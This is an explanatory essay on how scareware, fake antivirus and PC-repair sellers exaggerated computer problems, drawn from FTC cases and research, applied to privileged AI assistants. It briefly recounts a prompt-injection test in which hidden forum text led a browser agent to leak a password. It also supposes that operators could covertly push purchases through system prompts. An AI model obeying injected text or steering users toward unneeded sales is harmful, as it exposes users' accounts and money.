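# What the history of deceptive system utilities predicts for privileged AI assistants

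## What are system utilities and AI assistants allowed to do on a computer?

System utilities are programs that inspect, clean, repair or protect a computer. Antivirus programs are the best known, and others include registry cleaners, PC optimizers and driver updaters. Most do roughly what their makers promise, but for more than twenty years some sellers have used the access these programs need to exaggerate problems, sell unnecessary upgrades and avoid detection by security software. AI assistants, which are products that use a language model to answer a user's requests, now receive wide access to personal computers too. Many can open files, run commands and buy things. The history of system utilities may help predict what sellers of AI assistants will be tempted to do, but any comparison has to start with what each kind of software can read and change, and how much of this its user can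 check.

### What the utilities do

An antivirus program looks for malicious code, in the simplest method by comparing each file with a list of signatures, which are features that known infections share. Virus writers respond by changing those features. Early viruses added their code to the end of a legitimate program, so antivirus makers began to check for program files that had suddenly grown longer. Second Thoughts' *We’re In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* recounts how the "Chernobyl" virus then escaped this check by hiding in small stretches of unused space inside files. To catch a virus like that, a scanner has to read the contents of every file on the machine, whoever owns it.

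A registry cleaner works on the Windows Registry, where Windows keeps its settings, user preferences, and details of hardware and installed programs. According to The Windows Club, the registry is a set of files called hives, most of them in a system folder. Uninstalled programs often leave entries behind, which the cleaner searches for and offers to delete. Microsoft once offered its own cleaners, including RegClean and RegMaid, but dropped them starting with Windows XP.

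Optimizers delete temporary files, stop programs from starting with the computer and change settings that supposedly affect speed. A driver is a program that the operating system uses to control a device such as a printer or graphics card. Driver updaters compare the installed versions with a catalogue and download newer ones. Many products put all of these functions behind a single "scan" button.

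### Why a scanner needs more access than a word processor

On a modern Windows computer, a word processor runs with the rights of the person who started it, so it can open that person's documents but can't alter Windows itself or read another user's private files. A program with administrator rights can do both, and it can install software for everyone who uses the machine. Windows shows a prompt before it grants those rights, and the user has to click yes if a utility needs them to run a scan. Code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, has even greater access because the kernel controls memory, hardware and every running program. Outside companies can add code to the kernel by writing a driver.

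These boundaries are newer than antivirus software. Second Thoughts notes that in Windows 95 any program could do anything to any data on the machine, and that developers routinely relied on this. Microsoft fixed the problem only by moving its customers to a different operating system, Windows NT, and the migration took until Windows XP became mainstream in the 2000s.

Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security vendors want to run code in the kernel. A kernel driver can watch the whole system and load before malicious code that hides in the start-up process. It is notified whenever a program creates or changes a file, so it can scan a download as soon as the browser saves it. It also resists tampering, since vendors want protection that malware can't turn off even after gaining administrator rights. A driver's maker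 could use the same resistance to stop the computer's owner from turning it off.

Running software in the kernel makes a computer less reliable, because an error there brings down the whole machine, while an ordinary program that fails can restart. In July 2024, a memory error in a driver from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis*, almost all security products before Windows Vista (2007) consisted of several complex kernel drivers that intercepted the kernel's own internal calls. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private trial of a platform that lets antivirus programs run outside the kernel, as other apps do.

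Many utilities also have access to the web browser. An antivirus maker may add an extension that checks links for known scams, and the permissions needed for this often let the extension read the pages a person visits as well. A utility can change the home page or search engine without a kernel driver, and often without administrator rights. Microsoft conceded in *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) that apps were increasingly overriding users' settings and installing additional software without their awareness or consent. It promised to phase in smartphone-style prompts that would appear when an app tries to access files, the camera or the microphone.

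### From fraud to nuisance

Malware is software written to harm or exploit the people whose computers it runs on, such as a virus or password stealer. Scareware reports false or exaggerated problems to get the user to pay to remove them. Fake antivirus is scareware that imitates a virus scanner and reports infections that do not exist. Adware earns money from advertisements, which it may insert into unrelated web pages.

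Security vendors use a vaguer label, potentially unwanted program (PUP), for software that is not plainly malicious but behaves in ways users object to. According to Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero in *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services*, PUPs differ from malware mainly in how they are installed. Malware usually installs itself silently, often through a security hole, whereas the user has approved a PUP's installation, "consciously or not", perhaps by clicking through another program's installer. Their examples include programs that push people to buy licences of dubious value, and the one they name is the registry optimizer.

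Between January 2013 and July 2014, 54% of the 3.9 million computers studied by Kotzias and colleagues had a PUP installed. The computers' owners used Symantec's security products and had agreed to share their data. The researchers counted only digitally signed programs, so the true share may have been higher. They classed any signed file flagged by at least four antivirus engines as a PUP, so the 54% measures software that antivirus vendors objected to, and some owners may have been content with it.

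The mildest cases involve honest software that is sold aggressively. The scanner works and finds real infections, but it also shows renewal warnings in red or a countdown to the end of a discount that will return the next week. The difference between nagging and deception is one of degree, and security vendors eventually wrote criteria for where to draw the line.

### Why a computer scan is a credence good

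People with no mechanical knowledge are often told to ask the garage for the old part after a repair. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with this advice because it guards against two frauds. The mechanic can't bill for a part he never replaced, and a customer who can inspect the old part can see whether it was broken.

Economists call a good or service of this kind a credence good. The seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often can't judge this even after paying. If a garage replaces an entire engine and the car runs again, the owner can't tell whether a small adjustment would have been enough. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) uses car repair to distinguish three kinds of cheating. A mechanic may replace more than the car needs (overprovision), do too little to get it running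 (underprovision), or do the right repair and bill for a bigger one (overcharging).

Each remedy solves only part of the problem. If the law makes the garage liable for a car that still doesn't run, the garage no longer profits from doing too little, but it may still sell the owner an unnecessary engine. If the customer can verify what the garage did, overcharging becomes harder, although a mechanic can still show the customer a worn part from another car. Another remedy is to separate diagnosis from sale. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of doctors and pharmacies, where a doctor who does not sell drugs earns nothing by prescribing too many.

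Computer repair fits the pattern, and economists have tested it. For *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023), Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter bought twelve refurbished laptops in perfect order and slid the memory modules slightly out of their slots, a fault fixed by pushing them back in. Helpers then took the laptops to repair shops in five German cities. When the customer did not suggest a cause, shops charged 38.21 euros on average, close to the usual diagnosis fee of about 36 euros. But 42% of them charged more than that fee, which the researchers read as a sign of mistreatment, and a quarter charged 15 euros or less. When the customer wrongly guessed that the main board might be to blame, the average rose to 67.10 euros, excluding one bill of 450 euros. In a separate survey of 30 shops, 26 said that a wrong guess would add little or no time to the work.

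In another field experiment, *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter studied repair shops that knew an insurer would cover the bill. The University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers* reports that this raised repair costs by 80%.

The buyer of a computer scan knows less than these customers did. Their laptops would not start before the repair and did start afterwards, so they could at least check the result. Someone who runs a registry cleaner may not have noticed any problem. The program reports 300 errors, the user pays, and the program then reports none. The same seller diagnoses the problem, fixes it and certifies the fix, and the buyer cannot check whether the work was needed or done. A liability rule is hard to apply here, since the computer worked before and works now. Cost doesn't restrain the seller either.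 A garage that replaces a sound engine has to buy the new one, whereas a software company can delete 300 harmless registry entries on a million computers for almost nothing.

Antivirus software is somewhat easier to judge than registry cleaners, because a laboratory can run a scanner against known malware and count what it misses. But this doesn't help individual users much, since they still can't tell whether a reported infection is real.

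### What an AI agent can reach

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. An AI assistant built on such a model is an agent when it also takes actions with software tools. For example, it may open a file or fill in a web form, read the result, and use that to choose the next step. The company that deploys the assistant is called the operator. It may have trained the model itself, or it may pay another company to use one, as a shop might to put a chat assistant on its website. The operator writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages and that users normally do not see. These instructions can set a tone, rule out a topic, or name products to recommend. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that agents use to call outside tools and receive their results. On Windows,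 MCP servers link agents to apps and system tools.

An agent needs no kernel driver. Its privileged access consists mostly in acting with the user's own accounts, and it comes in several forms.

Access to files is the most familiar kind of permission. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview in which an agent could read and write files in the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. The user could always allow access, be asked each time, or never allow it. The feature was off by default, and Microsoft stated the principle that an agent must never have more rights than the person it acts for. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that the agent ran under a separate account so that the computer's records would distinguish its actions from the user's.

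An agent can do more through the command line, a text window in which a single typed line can start a program or erase a folder. Agents that write software use it constantly. HotHardware's *Microsoft Warns Windows 11 AI Agents May Hallucinate Or Even Install Malware* describes several accidents. In one, a Google coding agent told to tidy a folder destroyed files by moving them to a directory that did not exist.

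In a browser where the user is already logged in, an agent can open the bank's website as that user. An agent with email access can read years of correspondence, including receipts and password resets. Second Thoughts describes how outsiders can exploit both kinds of access through prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in text that the agent will read. In one test, researchers posted white text on a white background in a web forum and asked a browser agent to summarize the page. The agent created a temporary password for the test account and passed it to the supposed attacker. Agents can also be given access to payment through a stored card or a shop account. Microsoft's principles for the preview would let agents see card data only for specific purposes that the user has authorized.

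Outside software can also restrict what an agent does. Microsoft made such a layer generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026). The announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent may change the site's files and read the server's configuration, but the container blocks any attempt to edit that configuration, regardless of the model's output. Developers and IT administrators set these limits. Households have no IT administrator, so the developer sets them there.

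### "My laptop is slow"

Suppose a laptop has become slow because its disk is nearly full and a video-call program starts every time Windows does. The owner doesn't know that free tools that come with Windows can fix both problems in a few minutes.

The owner might download a free optimizer and approve the administrator prompt. The optimizer can then list every start-up program, measure the disk, and read the registry, the drivers and the browser's extensions. It can delete files, disable the video-call program and install new drivers. It can also set itself to run at every start and show a notice whenever its maker chooses. It will find the full disk, but it may also list several hundred registry entries under the same red heading, with a button that leads to a payment page. Its programmers wrote those messages in advance for all users. With administrator rights, the optimizer could also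 open the owner's letters, but a typical one cannot understand them.

The owner might instead type the complaint to an agent that has access to files, the command line, the browser, email and a stored card. With a few commands, the agent can find the full disk and the video-call program. Some repairs need administrator rights, which the owner has to grant by approving a prompt, as with the optimizer. The agent can also find the laptop's receipt in the mailbox, work out that the warranty ended in March, and learn from the Documents folder that the owner edits video for a living. It can then explain the problem in a paragraph written for the owner and answer questions about it. It can move old footage to an external drive or delete it. It can also buy more memory, a cloud storage plan or a new laptop, and it can install an optimizer.

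An assistant with fewer permissions can do less. In a chat window on a computer maker's website, it can access only what the owner types and can only give advice. It might still advise buying a new laptop, and the owner couldn't see whether the operator had written that recommendation into the system prompt.

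## How did utilities turn a free scan into a sale?

A free scan is an ordinary way to sell computer services. Techdirt's *Office Depot And Partner Ordered To Pay $35 Million For Tricking Consumers*, whose writer spent years selling IT support to businesses, describes the honest version. The seller runs an assessment program on a prospective client's machine, and a factual report of the risks persuades the client to pay for help. Deceptive sellers also ran a scan and produced a report, but the report's contents didn't depend on the computer's condition.

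The best-documented examples come from lawsuits by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In 2019 it sued the retail chain Office Depot and its software supplier, Support.com. In 2024 it sued Restoro and Reimage, two affiliated companies that sold repair software online. All four companies settled without a trial, so no court has ruled on whether the FTC's allegations were true. Some of the evidence is still persuasive, because it consists of test purchases, a scan report and messages that employees wrote at the time.

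### From the pop-up to the technician

Restoro and Reimage reached many of their buyers through pop-up adverts that looked like messages from Microsoft Windows. According to ThePrint, one typical warning read "System damage: 28.1%–Immediate removal required!", and others warned of permanent damage within minutes. A web page can't inspect the Windows files of the computer that displays it, so the 28.1% wasn't a real measurement. *Scareware scam* (Cluley, 2024) reports that Restoro also used Google search adverts, which would have reached people already looking for help.

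The pop-ups urged people to run a free scan. According to the FTC, this scan typically reported serious issues regardless of the computer's health. The results appeared to confirm the pop-ups' warnings, and many people who would doubt an unknown website would find a program running on their own computer more convincing.

The user had to buy software for $27 to $58 to "fix" the problems, and the purchase then led to a phone call. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) against Paddle, a British company that processed the payments, reproduces the confirmation page that Restoro's buyers saw. The page had a "repair key" and a download link, which is normally all a buyer needs, but it also had instructions to activate the software by calling a toll-free number and a promise that staff would install it for free.

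The FTC alleged that the companies designed this activation step to send buyers to a sales line. One buyer wrote to Paddle in March 2021 that they had expected an automated call, but a "so-called 'Support' person" spent an hour going through their computer and recommending upgrades and renewals.

On such calls, the telemarketer took remote control of the customer's computer and pointed to supposed faults. The telemarketer then said that the software the customer had just bought could not fix them by itself and that a technician would have to do it. The technician's work cost another $199 to $499, according to a consumer alert from the FTC (2024).

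Other sellers used the same sequence. In its complaint against Paddle, the FTC described PC Vark, an Indian company whose software cost between $60 and $118. One buyer paid $118.80 in November 2017 and then spent more than $700 during two and a half hours on the phone. Another paid $60 for a Mac cleaner and $600 to the telemarketers, explaining that "because they had control of my computer I felt I had to purchase". These are complaints from unhappy customers, so they can't show what a typical buyer spent. But they match what Paddle's head of risk wrote to its chief executive in 2018, that PC Vark was leading customers to "the dodgy phone selling where people take over their computers".

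Besides bringing in money, the cheap licence showed the seller who had believed the scan. It also gave those people a reason to phone, so a stranger's request for remote access seemed like ordinary support. A Paddle account manager described the target user of Restoro and Reimage as "a non-technical person above 50".

### What the scans found on a healthy computer

To test the programs, FTC investigators made four undercover purchases using a computer that had antivirus software installed and no performance or security problems. According to Courthouse News' *FTC targets online computer repair tool scams Restoro and Reimage*, Restoro reported 552 issues requiring repair on June 29, 2022, and Reimage reported 1,244 on the same computer on August 3. The issues included "junk files", "crashed programs", "PC privacy issues" and "broken registry issues".

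Both websites then offered three repair plans. All four purchases led to a phone call in which a telemarketer falsely claimed that the computer had problems and tried to sell a technician's services.

The number of issues more than doubled in five weeks. Ordinary use of the computer may explain some of the increase, and the two programs may have counted issues differently. Either way, a buyer could learn little from the number, because a program that finds hundreds of issues on a healthy computer will probably find hundreds on any computer.

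Four purchases on one machine aren't enough to tell how many customers paid for repairs they didn't need, and some customers surely had infected or failing computers. But a scan is informative only if it gives different results for healthy and unhealthy computers, and the FTC's test suggests that these scans did not. Even a customer with an infected computer could not have learned of the infection from a report that a healthy computer would also have received.

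The FTC filed its complaint in March 2024 with an order the companies had already agreed to. The order required Restoro and Reimage to pay $26 million and prohibits them from misrepresenting security or performance issues and from deceptive telemarketing. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, a much lower standard than proof at trial. Its investigators could describe four occasions first-hand, but the claim that the companies deceived customers for years remains an allegation, although letters from buyers to Paddle support it. According to Courthouse News, card networks, payment companies and a firm Reimage had hired to certify its services had also been sending warnings since October 2018.

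In March 2025 the FTC announced 736,375 PayPal payments to customers, worth more than $25.5 million in total. The average payment was about $35, close to the price of the software and far below the price of a technician's services. Customers accepted just over $13.1 million, or 51%, according to a later FTC notice announcing checks for those who had not accepted their payments. In the notice, the FTC gave no reason for the low figure. Perhaps some customers distrusted an unexpected email about money because they had been misled by a message about their computer.

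### Four boxes at Office Depot

Unlike Restoro and Reimage, which were obscure companies that found their customers online, Office Depot was a well-known chain, and people brought their computers to its stores. From at least 2009 until November 2016, Office Depot and OfficeMax, which merged in 2013, offered free check-ups using PC Health Check, a program supplied by Support.com. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2019) calls PC Health Check "a software program designed as a sales tool".

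An employee ran the program in front of the customer. As the FTC describes it, the first screen asked whether the computer had any of four problems, each with a box to tick:

- frequent pop-ups or other problems that prevented browsing
- a PC that had recently become much slower or was too slow to use
- frequent warnings of a virus infection, or requests to pay for virus removal
- frequent crashes

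The program then displayed the progress of a scan, but according to the FTC, the scan did not affect the diagnosis. If the employee had ticked any of the four boxes, the program reported "malware symptoms" or, for a time, "infections". If an owner had truthfully said that a laptop with a full disk was slow, the program would have reported malware symptoms.

Slowness is a particularly poor basis for a diagnosis because, according to Techdirt, people in the IT industry expect any user to say yes when asked whether their machine is running slowly. Someone who kept seeing pop-ups like Restoro's could also truthfully tick the box about virus warnings, so one company's fake warning could lead to another company's false diagnosis.

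Accounts differ on whether the program looked for malware. The law firm Mintz (2019) wrote that the program did not perform a scan. The Washington State Attorney General's *An estimated 14,000 Washingtonians paid for repair services they may not have* describes "a simple scan" whose outcome did not affect the report. In both accounts, the customer's answers determined the result.

An employee and a customer could both be honest and still produce a false diagnosis without knowing it. According to the complaint, quoted in *Office Depot Fined For Deceiving Customers* (Harton, 2019), employees learned to read each statement to the customer and tick the boxes that matched the answers.

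A button on the result screen led to recommended repair services, which could cost hundreds of dollars. Support.com's staff did the repairs remotely, and the two companies split the proceeds. Both earned more when the program reported malware, so involving two companies did not separate the diagnosis from the sale.

Store employees were also under pressure to sell. The FTC alleged that Office Depot told them to turn at least half of PC Health Check runs into sales of technical services. HeraldNet's *How a major tech retailer allegedly exploited hacking fears* reports that employees who met weekly goals received promotions and extra commissions, while management reprimanded those who repeatedly fell short. A former employee quoted in eTeknix's *Office Depot Caught Scamming Customers with Unnecessary Malware Cleaning Charges* said that staff had to run the program on every computer brought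 into the store.

In 2012 an OfficeMax employee complained to corporate management about "being TRICKED into lying" to customers. Two years later another employee reported that the program "finds malware symptoms but independent scans reveal no issues". In May 2013, between these complaints, OfficeMax told its stores not to run the program again after a repair, according to Miami Herald's *Office Depot to pay $25 million after FTC says it suckered consumers*. With the box ticked, the program would still have reported a problem. If the FTC described this instruction correctly, someone at the company understood that a successful repair could not change the result, but the program stayed in use for another three years.

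In 2013, Support.com and the internet company AOL paid $8.5 million to settle claims about an earlier product's free scans, according to Bitdefender.

In 2016 the Seattle television station KIRO tested PC Health Check by taking new computers that had never been online to stores in Washington and Oregon. Consumerist's *Office Depot Allegedly Diagnosing Computers With Nonexistent Viruses To Meet Sales Goals* (2016) says that technicians reported symptoms of malware on four of six and offered repairs for up to $200. An independent security firm found no symptoms on any of them. When a Boston station repeated the test, stores diagnosed malware on two of three computers. The samples were small, but a new computer that has never been online should produce no such diagnoses. One technician, however, noticed that the laptop was new and advised ignoring the program's result, according to Tom's Guide's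 *Office Depot Faked Malware Infections on New PCs (Report)*.

Office Depot suspended the program after KIRO's report. In the March 2019 settlement, it agreed to pay $25 million and Support.com agreed to pay $10 million. Neither company admitted or denied the allegations, and Office Depot said it wanted to avoid protracted litigation. The FTC later sent 541,247 refund checks, averaging $63.35. Washington State reached a separate $900,000 settlement and estimated that 14,000 of its residents had bought repairs between 2012 and 2016, typically for $150 to $200, more than twice the average federal refund.

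### Inventing, inflating, withholding and charging

These sellers used four techniques, often several on the same customer. They invented problems, exaggerated harmless ones, withheld the details customers needed to verify a reported problem, or offered no fix except a paid one.

Office Depot invented a diagnosis from a ticked box, and Restoro's telemarketers invented one too. SecurityWeek's *Tech Support Firms Agree to $26M FTC Settlement Over Fake Services* describes how the telemarketers showed undercover investigators results from VirusTotal, a website that checks a submitted file with dozens of antivirus programs. The results came from other computers, but they presented them as infections on the investigators' computer. An invented problem is relatively easy to expose, because someone who knows that a computer is clean only has to bring it in and wait for the diagnosis.

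Inflation is harder to expose because the seller can point to something real. The leftover registry entries that a cleaner lists do exist, but the suggestion that they need repair is false. Restoro and Reimage counted "broken registry issues" and junk files in the same total as crashed programs, so the customer saw one large number with no indication of which items, if any, mattered.

The telemarketers did something similar with Event Viewer, a Windows tool that shows a log of events on the computer. Even on a healthy machine the log contains errors and warnings, for instance after someone mistypes a password. According to Courthouse News, the telemarketers presented a series of these entries as proof of a fault. Paddle's risk team also found reports that Reimage's agents described advertising cookies as viruses. These cookies are small pieces of data that websites store in a browser to recognize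 a visitor. They may be bad for privacy, but they can't infect anything.

Both kinds of false claim are harder to check when the report leaves out detail. The FTC's *Office Depot PC Support Agent Report* (2019), an exhibit in the court case, reproduces a report that PC Health Check generated on September 24, 2015. That report rated the computer's overall health "POOR" because of one unsolved critical problem, yet it rated the antivirus software, the firewall, Windows Update and a "Quick Malware Scan" as "Optimal". The critical problem appeared only as "Malware Symptoms Found", with no file name, infection name or description of the symptoms, so the customer had nothing to look up or show to another technician.

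Honest antivirus programs also keep their messages short, since most people don't want a list of file paths, but they can still name the infected file for a user who asks. PC Health Check also gave precise details, but about things that didn't matter. The same report states that the program had removed 11.86 megabytes of junk files (including 12,121.53 kilobytes of temporary files), which is less space than a handful of photographs takes up.

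The remaining technique is to present payment as the only solution. Next to its one critical problem, the scan report recommended a "Diagnostic, Repair and Protection service" and gave a number to call. It didn't suggest a full scan with the antivirus program it had rated "Optimal". Telemarketers for Restoro and Reimage went further and told buyers that their first purchase was inadequate, to sell them a second. In May 2021 a buyer complained that a representative had tried to charge $299 for help with Microsoft problems, although Microsoft offers free support with most of its Office subscriptions.

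A seller can use this last technique without making a false statement. A cleaner may correctly report a full disk but offer only a paid licence, so the owner pays for something Windows does for free. A clean-computer test would not detect this, because the program could pass it and still mislead people whose computers do have a problem. The tester would also need to know what else could have solved the problem, and at what price. Some of PC Vark's customers found out about other options only afterwards. Two of them wrote to Paddle in 2018 that they had needed help from Apple's support staff to remove PC Vark's software.

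## Why did deceptive utilities make money?

Most people who see a false virus warning don't pay, but sellers of fake antivirus software made money from the few who did. *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software* (Stone-Gross, Abman and colleagues, 2011) analyses the records of three criminal businesses, which are the best evidence of how many people paid. About one in fifty installations led to a sale, and the three businesses took in more than $130 million.

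### Three firms' own records

Computer scientists and economists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, ran suspicious programs in an automated test system that logged their network traffic. Fake antivirus programs reported each new installation to a server so that the seller could credit the distributor responsible, and the researchers used these reports to find the servers. They sent the evidence to the hosting companies, which shut the servers down and gave the researchers access to the contents. Of the 21 servers, 17 only relayed traffic. The other four held databases of installations, sales, refunds and conversations with customers.

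The researchers called the businesses AV1, AV2 and AV3 to protect police investigations. Licences cost between $49.95 for six months and $99.90 for a lifetime, including AV3's compulsory support fee. An unhappy buyer could ask the seller for a refund or dispute the payment with the card issuer, which could then reverse it (a chargeback). The rates below come from the paper's raw counts, because some of its printed percentages differ slightly.

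| | AV1 | AV2 | AV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Jan–Apr 2010 | Jan 2009–May 2010 | Mar 2008–Aug 2010 |
| Installations | 8.4 million | 6.6 million | 91.3 million |
| Sales | 189,342 | 137,219 | 1,969,953 |
| Sales per 100 installations | 2.25 | 2.07 | 2.16 |
| Revenue | $11.3 million | $5.0 million | $116.9 million |
| Revenue per installation | $1.35 | $0.76 | $1.28 |
| Refunds per 100 sales | 3.0 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
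| Chargebacks per 100 sales | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The revenue figures are less certain than the sales counts. For AV1, multiplying sales by list prices gives almost exactly the reported revenue. For AV2 and AV3, the same calculation gives about $8.6 million and $164 million, far more than the reported figures. Discounts or incomplete records could explain the gap. If records are missing, the true revenue per installation was higher.

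### Why one buyer in fifty was enough

Making another copy of a program costs almost nothing, so people who didn't buy cost the seller only what it had paid to reach them. If one person in fifty buys and each sale brings in $60, the average installation is worth $1.20, and the seller profits as long as it can reach a computer for less than that. At ten cents per installation, it would break even with one buyer in 600.

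Criminals could get programs onto people's computers very cheaply. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues) cites earlier research that put the black-market price of installing a program without the computer owner's knowledge at $0.02 to $0.18. AV3 took in about seven times the top of that range per installation.

The three fake antivirus firms relied on affiliates, outside distributors who earned commissions of 30% to 80% on sales. At those rates, an AV1 affiliate would have received between $0.40 and $1.08 per installation. AV1's most successful affiliate earned more than $1.8 million in about two months, and AV3's earned $3.86 million. Commissions moved much of the risk to the affiliates, since the firm owed them nothing if nobody bought. Of the 140 affiliates who enrolled with AV1, only 44 received any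 money. Those 44 averaged about $60,000 a month each, or roughly $5.3 million in total over two months, nearly half of what AV1 took in during the three months on record.

These economics favoured aggressive warnings. Showing another pop-up cost sellers nothing, and they lost little by annoying people who were never going to pay. An ordinary software company would worry about its reputation, but the fake antivirus firms could change their products' names. Complaints typically began to appear on web forums three to seven days after a firm started using a new name. AV2, which had server problems and kept the same names for longer, had the highest rates of refunds and chargebacks.

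### Why few buyers complained

Refunds and chargebacks together came to about 9% of the three firms' sales. The journalist Brian Krebs (Krebs on Security, 2010) found similar figures in a scareware distributor's financial records. In one wave of sales, 367 of more than 2,000 buyers tried to reverse the charge, and in another 163 of 1,678 did.

Krebs interviewed more than a dozen of the buyers. They all said that their computers had become unusable and that paying was the only way they could find to regain control. The program disappeared as soon as they entered their card details, so from their point of view the purchase had worked.

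One man had been searching for Symantec's antivirus software when the fake program appeared. He believed he had bought Symantec's product until Krebs contacted him. A social worker knew he had fallen for a scam but was too embarrassed to dispute the charge. Others gave up after the card company or the seller kept putting them off.

Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher, told Krebs that he had noticed fake antivirus software on a hotel's guest computer. When he alerted an employee, the man updated the fake program, ran a scan with it and said that nothing seemed to be wrong. The only way the employee knew to check a credence good was to use the seller's own software.

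Survey evidence suggests that victims of fraudulent computer repairs complain less often than fraud victims in general. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used FTC surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45% of cases, victims had complained to someone other than family and friends. The figure was 58% for people who had paid for something that never arrived, but below 20% for buyers of fraudulent computer repairs. Buyers may never learn that a repair was unnecessary, whereas they can easily tell that a parcel hasn't arrived. Those who still trust the repair may not show up in a fraud survey, in which case the true complaint rate is even lower.

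The few complaints people made often went to someone who could do little about the seller. According to Anderson, about 12% of fraud victims complained to a bank, card company or other payment provider, and fewer than 3% to a government body. When Krebs asked Visa why a new program against dishonest sellers of health supplements didn't cover fake antivirus, a Visa representative said the company was seeing far fewer chargebacks for it. Card networks used complaints to find fraud, which worked poorly for a product that buyers often thought had helped them.

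### Refunds that kept the card account open

The fake antivirus firms still had to limit chargebacks, because they needed to accept cards. Sellers normally accept cards through a payment processor, a company that passes card details to a network such as Visa and later pays the seller. The seller has to cover any chargebacks, but if it has disappeared, the processor pays. Processors therefore had a reason to drop sellers with many chargebacks, but they could also earn close to 15% of each transaction on accounts they classed as high-risk. Stone-Gross and colleagues found messages in which one small processor, knowing full well what its client was selling, advised the client on how to sell more.

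A refund returns the same money to the buyer as a chargeback, but it doesn't count towards the limit at which a seller loses its account. A dishonest firm can therefore save money by refusing most requests while chargebacks are low and granting more of them as the limit approaches. The researchers expressed this as a model. In a legitimate firm, refunds depend only on how many customers ask for one:

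refunds = α × requests

Here α is the share of requests that the firm grants. A fake antivirus firm follows the same rule when it is far from the limit. When its accumulated chargebacks come close to the limit, it grants an extra share, β:

refunds = (α + β) × requests

Suppose a firm normally grants 30 of every 100 refund requests but grants 80 when its account is at risk. Then α, the normal refund rate, is 0.3, and β, the increase when the account is at risk, is 0.5. A customer's chance of getting a refund therefore depends partly on how many other customers have recently disputed charges with their banks.

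To test this, the researchers compared daily refunds with daily chargebacks, controlling for average sales over the previous three days. At AV1, each additional chargeback was associated with 0.64 more refunds (confidence interval 0.16 to 1.12). The estimates for AV2 and AV3 were 1.23 and 0.72, and they barely changed after controlling for monthly and weekly patterns as well.

This doesn't prove that the firms were managing their chargebacks. A forum post exposing a program could lead some buyers to ask the seller for a refund and others to dispute the charge with their banks on the same day. The researchers couldn't observe refund requests directly, didn't know each firm's limit, and had no comparable data from legitimate firms. The timing does make it less likely that a batch of unusually unhappy buyers explains the pattern. AV1's chargebacks took on average almost 24 days longer than its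 refunds, so such a batch should have raised refunds first and chargebacks weeks later.

In March 2009, AV3's main payment processor froze its account for about a month because of high chargebacks. AV3 then granted more refunds, and its chargebacks fell. Its revenue averaged about $4 million a month, more than a third of the total it refunded in two and a half years.

Fake antivirus firms also used customer support to limit chargebacks and refunds. Bradbury's *Follow the Money* reports that one firm spent $6,000 to $7,000 a month on support. Stone-Gross considered this far better for the firm than dealing with many chargebacks and refunds. Support staff usually told angry customers how to remove the program, but they also warned that the computer was still infected and claimed that genuine antivirus companies were slandering their product.

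Firms could also hide chargebacks by spreading them across accounts. Some processors let a firm open several accounts and move its sales from one to the next every 30 to 45 days, so that no single account attracted attention. This could still help a seller today. Visa (2025) announced that from April 2026 it would treat a merchant's ratio of disputes and fraud reports as excessive at 1.5% in the United States and several other regions. The previous limit was 2.2%, according to the payment company Checkout.com's *What are the thresholds for disputes and fraud*, and in most regions the rule applies only above 1,500 disputes and fraud reports. AV3's chargebacks, at 1.6% of sales, would put it slightly over the new limit even without fraud reports. But if AV3 split its sales among enough accounts, each account might stay below the 1,500 minimum.

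A processor can hide chargebacks too. Paddle, which handled payments for Restoro and Reimage, combined many merchants' transactions under its own name. *Paddle's Payment Predicament*, a podcast episode from the law firm Troutman, notes that this masked the level of chargebacks. Paddle processed more than $37 million in payments for the two companies between April 2020 and June 2023, according to an FTC figure reported by SC Magazine UK. Its settlement with the FTC (2025) bars Paddle from using any tactic to avoid the card networks' risk monitoring.

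### Buying access to computers

Registry cleaners and similar programs usually reached computers through a more open trade called pay-per-install, in which software makers pay distributors for each computer where their program is installed. Thomas and colleagues describe three roles. The advertiser makes a program and wants more people to have it. The publisher distributes something people are already looking for, such as a free video player. The network connects the two by wrapping the publisher's program in its own downloader.

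Someone who wants the video player runs this downloader. It checks the computer's version of Windows and its browsers, then requests offers suited to that computer and country from the network's server. It shows the user one to ten of these offers. If the user accepts, it installs the player and the advertised programs. In one example, a single "Express Install" option added eight programs. The downloader then reports the installations to the network. The advertiser pays the network, which passes part of the money to the publisher.

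For a year from January 2015, the researchers, most of whom worked at Google, collected offers from four large networks every hour. Three kinds of program dominated the longest campaigns:

- ad injectors, which insert or replace adverts on the web pages a person visits
- browser hijackers, which change the search engine or start page and sell the resulting traffic
- cleanup utilities, which press users to pay for repairs

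One utility warned that "2203 items are slowing down your PC". Such programs kept showing pop-ups until the user uninstalled them or paid for a $30 to $40 subscription. The networks also delivered Skype, the Opera browser and several genuine antivirus products, so a program's presence in a bundle didn't show that it was deceptive.

Advertisers paid roughly $0.10 to $1.50 per installation. Installations cost the most in the United States, at about $1.50, compared with about $0.80 in Britain and only $0.02 to $0.10 in much of the world. These averages come from price lists that networks and resellers published to attract publishers, so they may not match what any particular advertiser paid.

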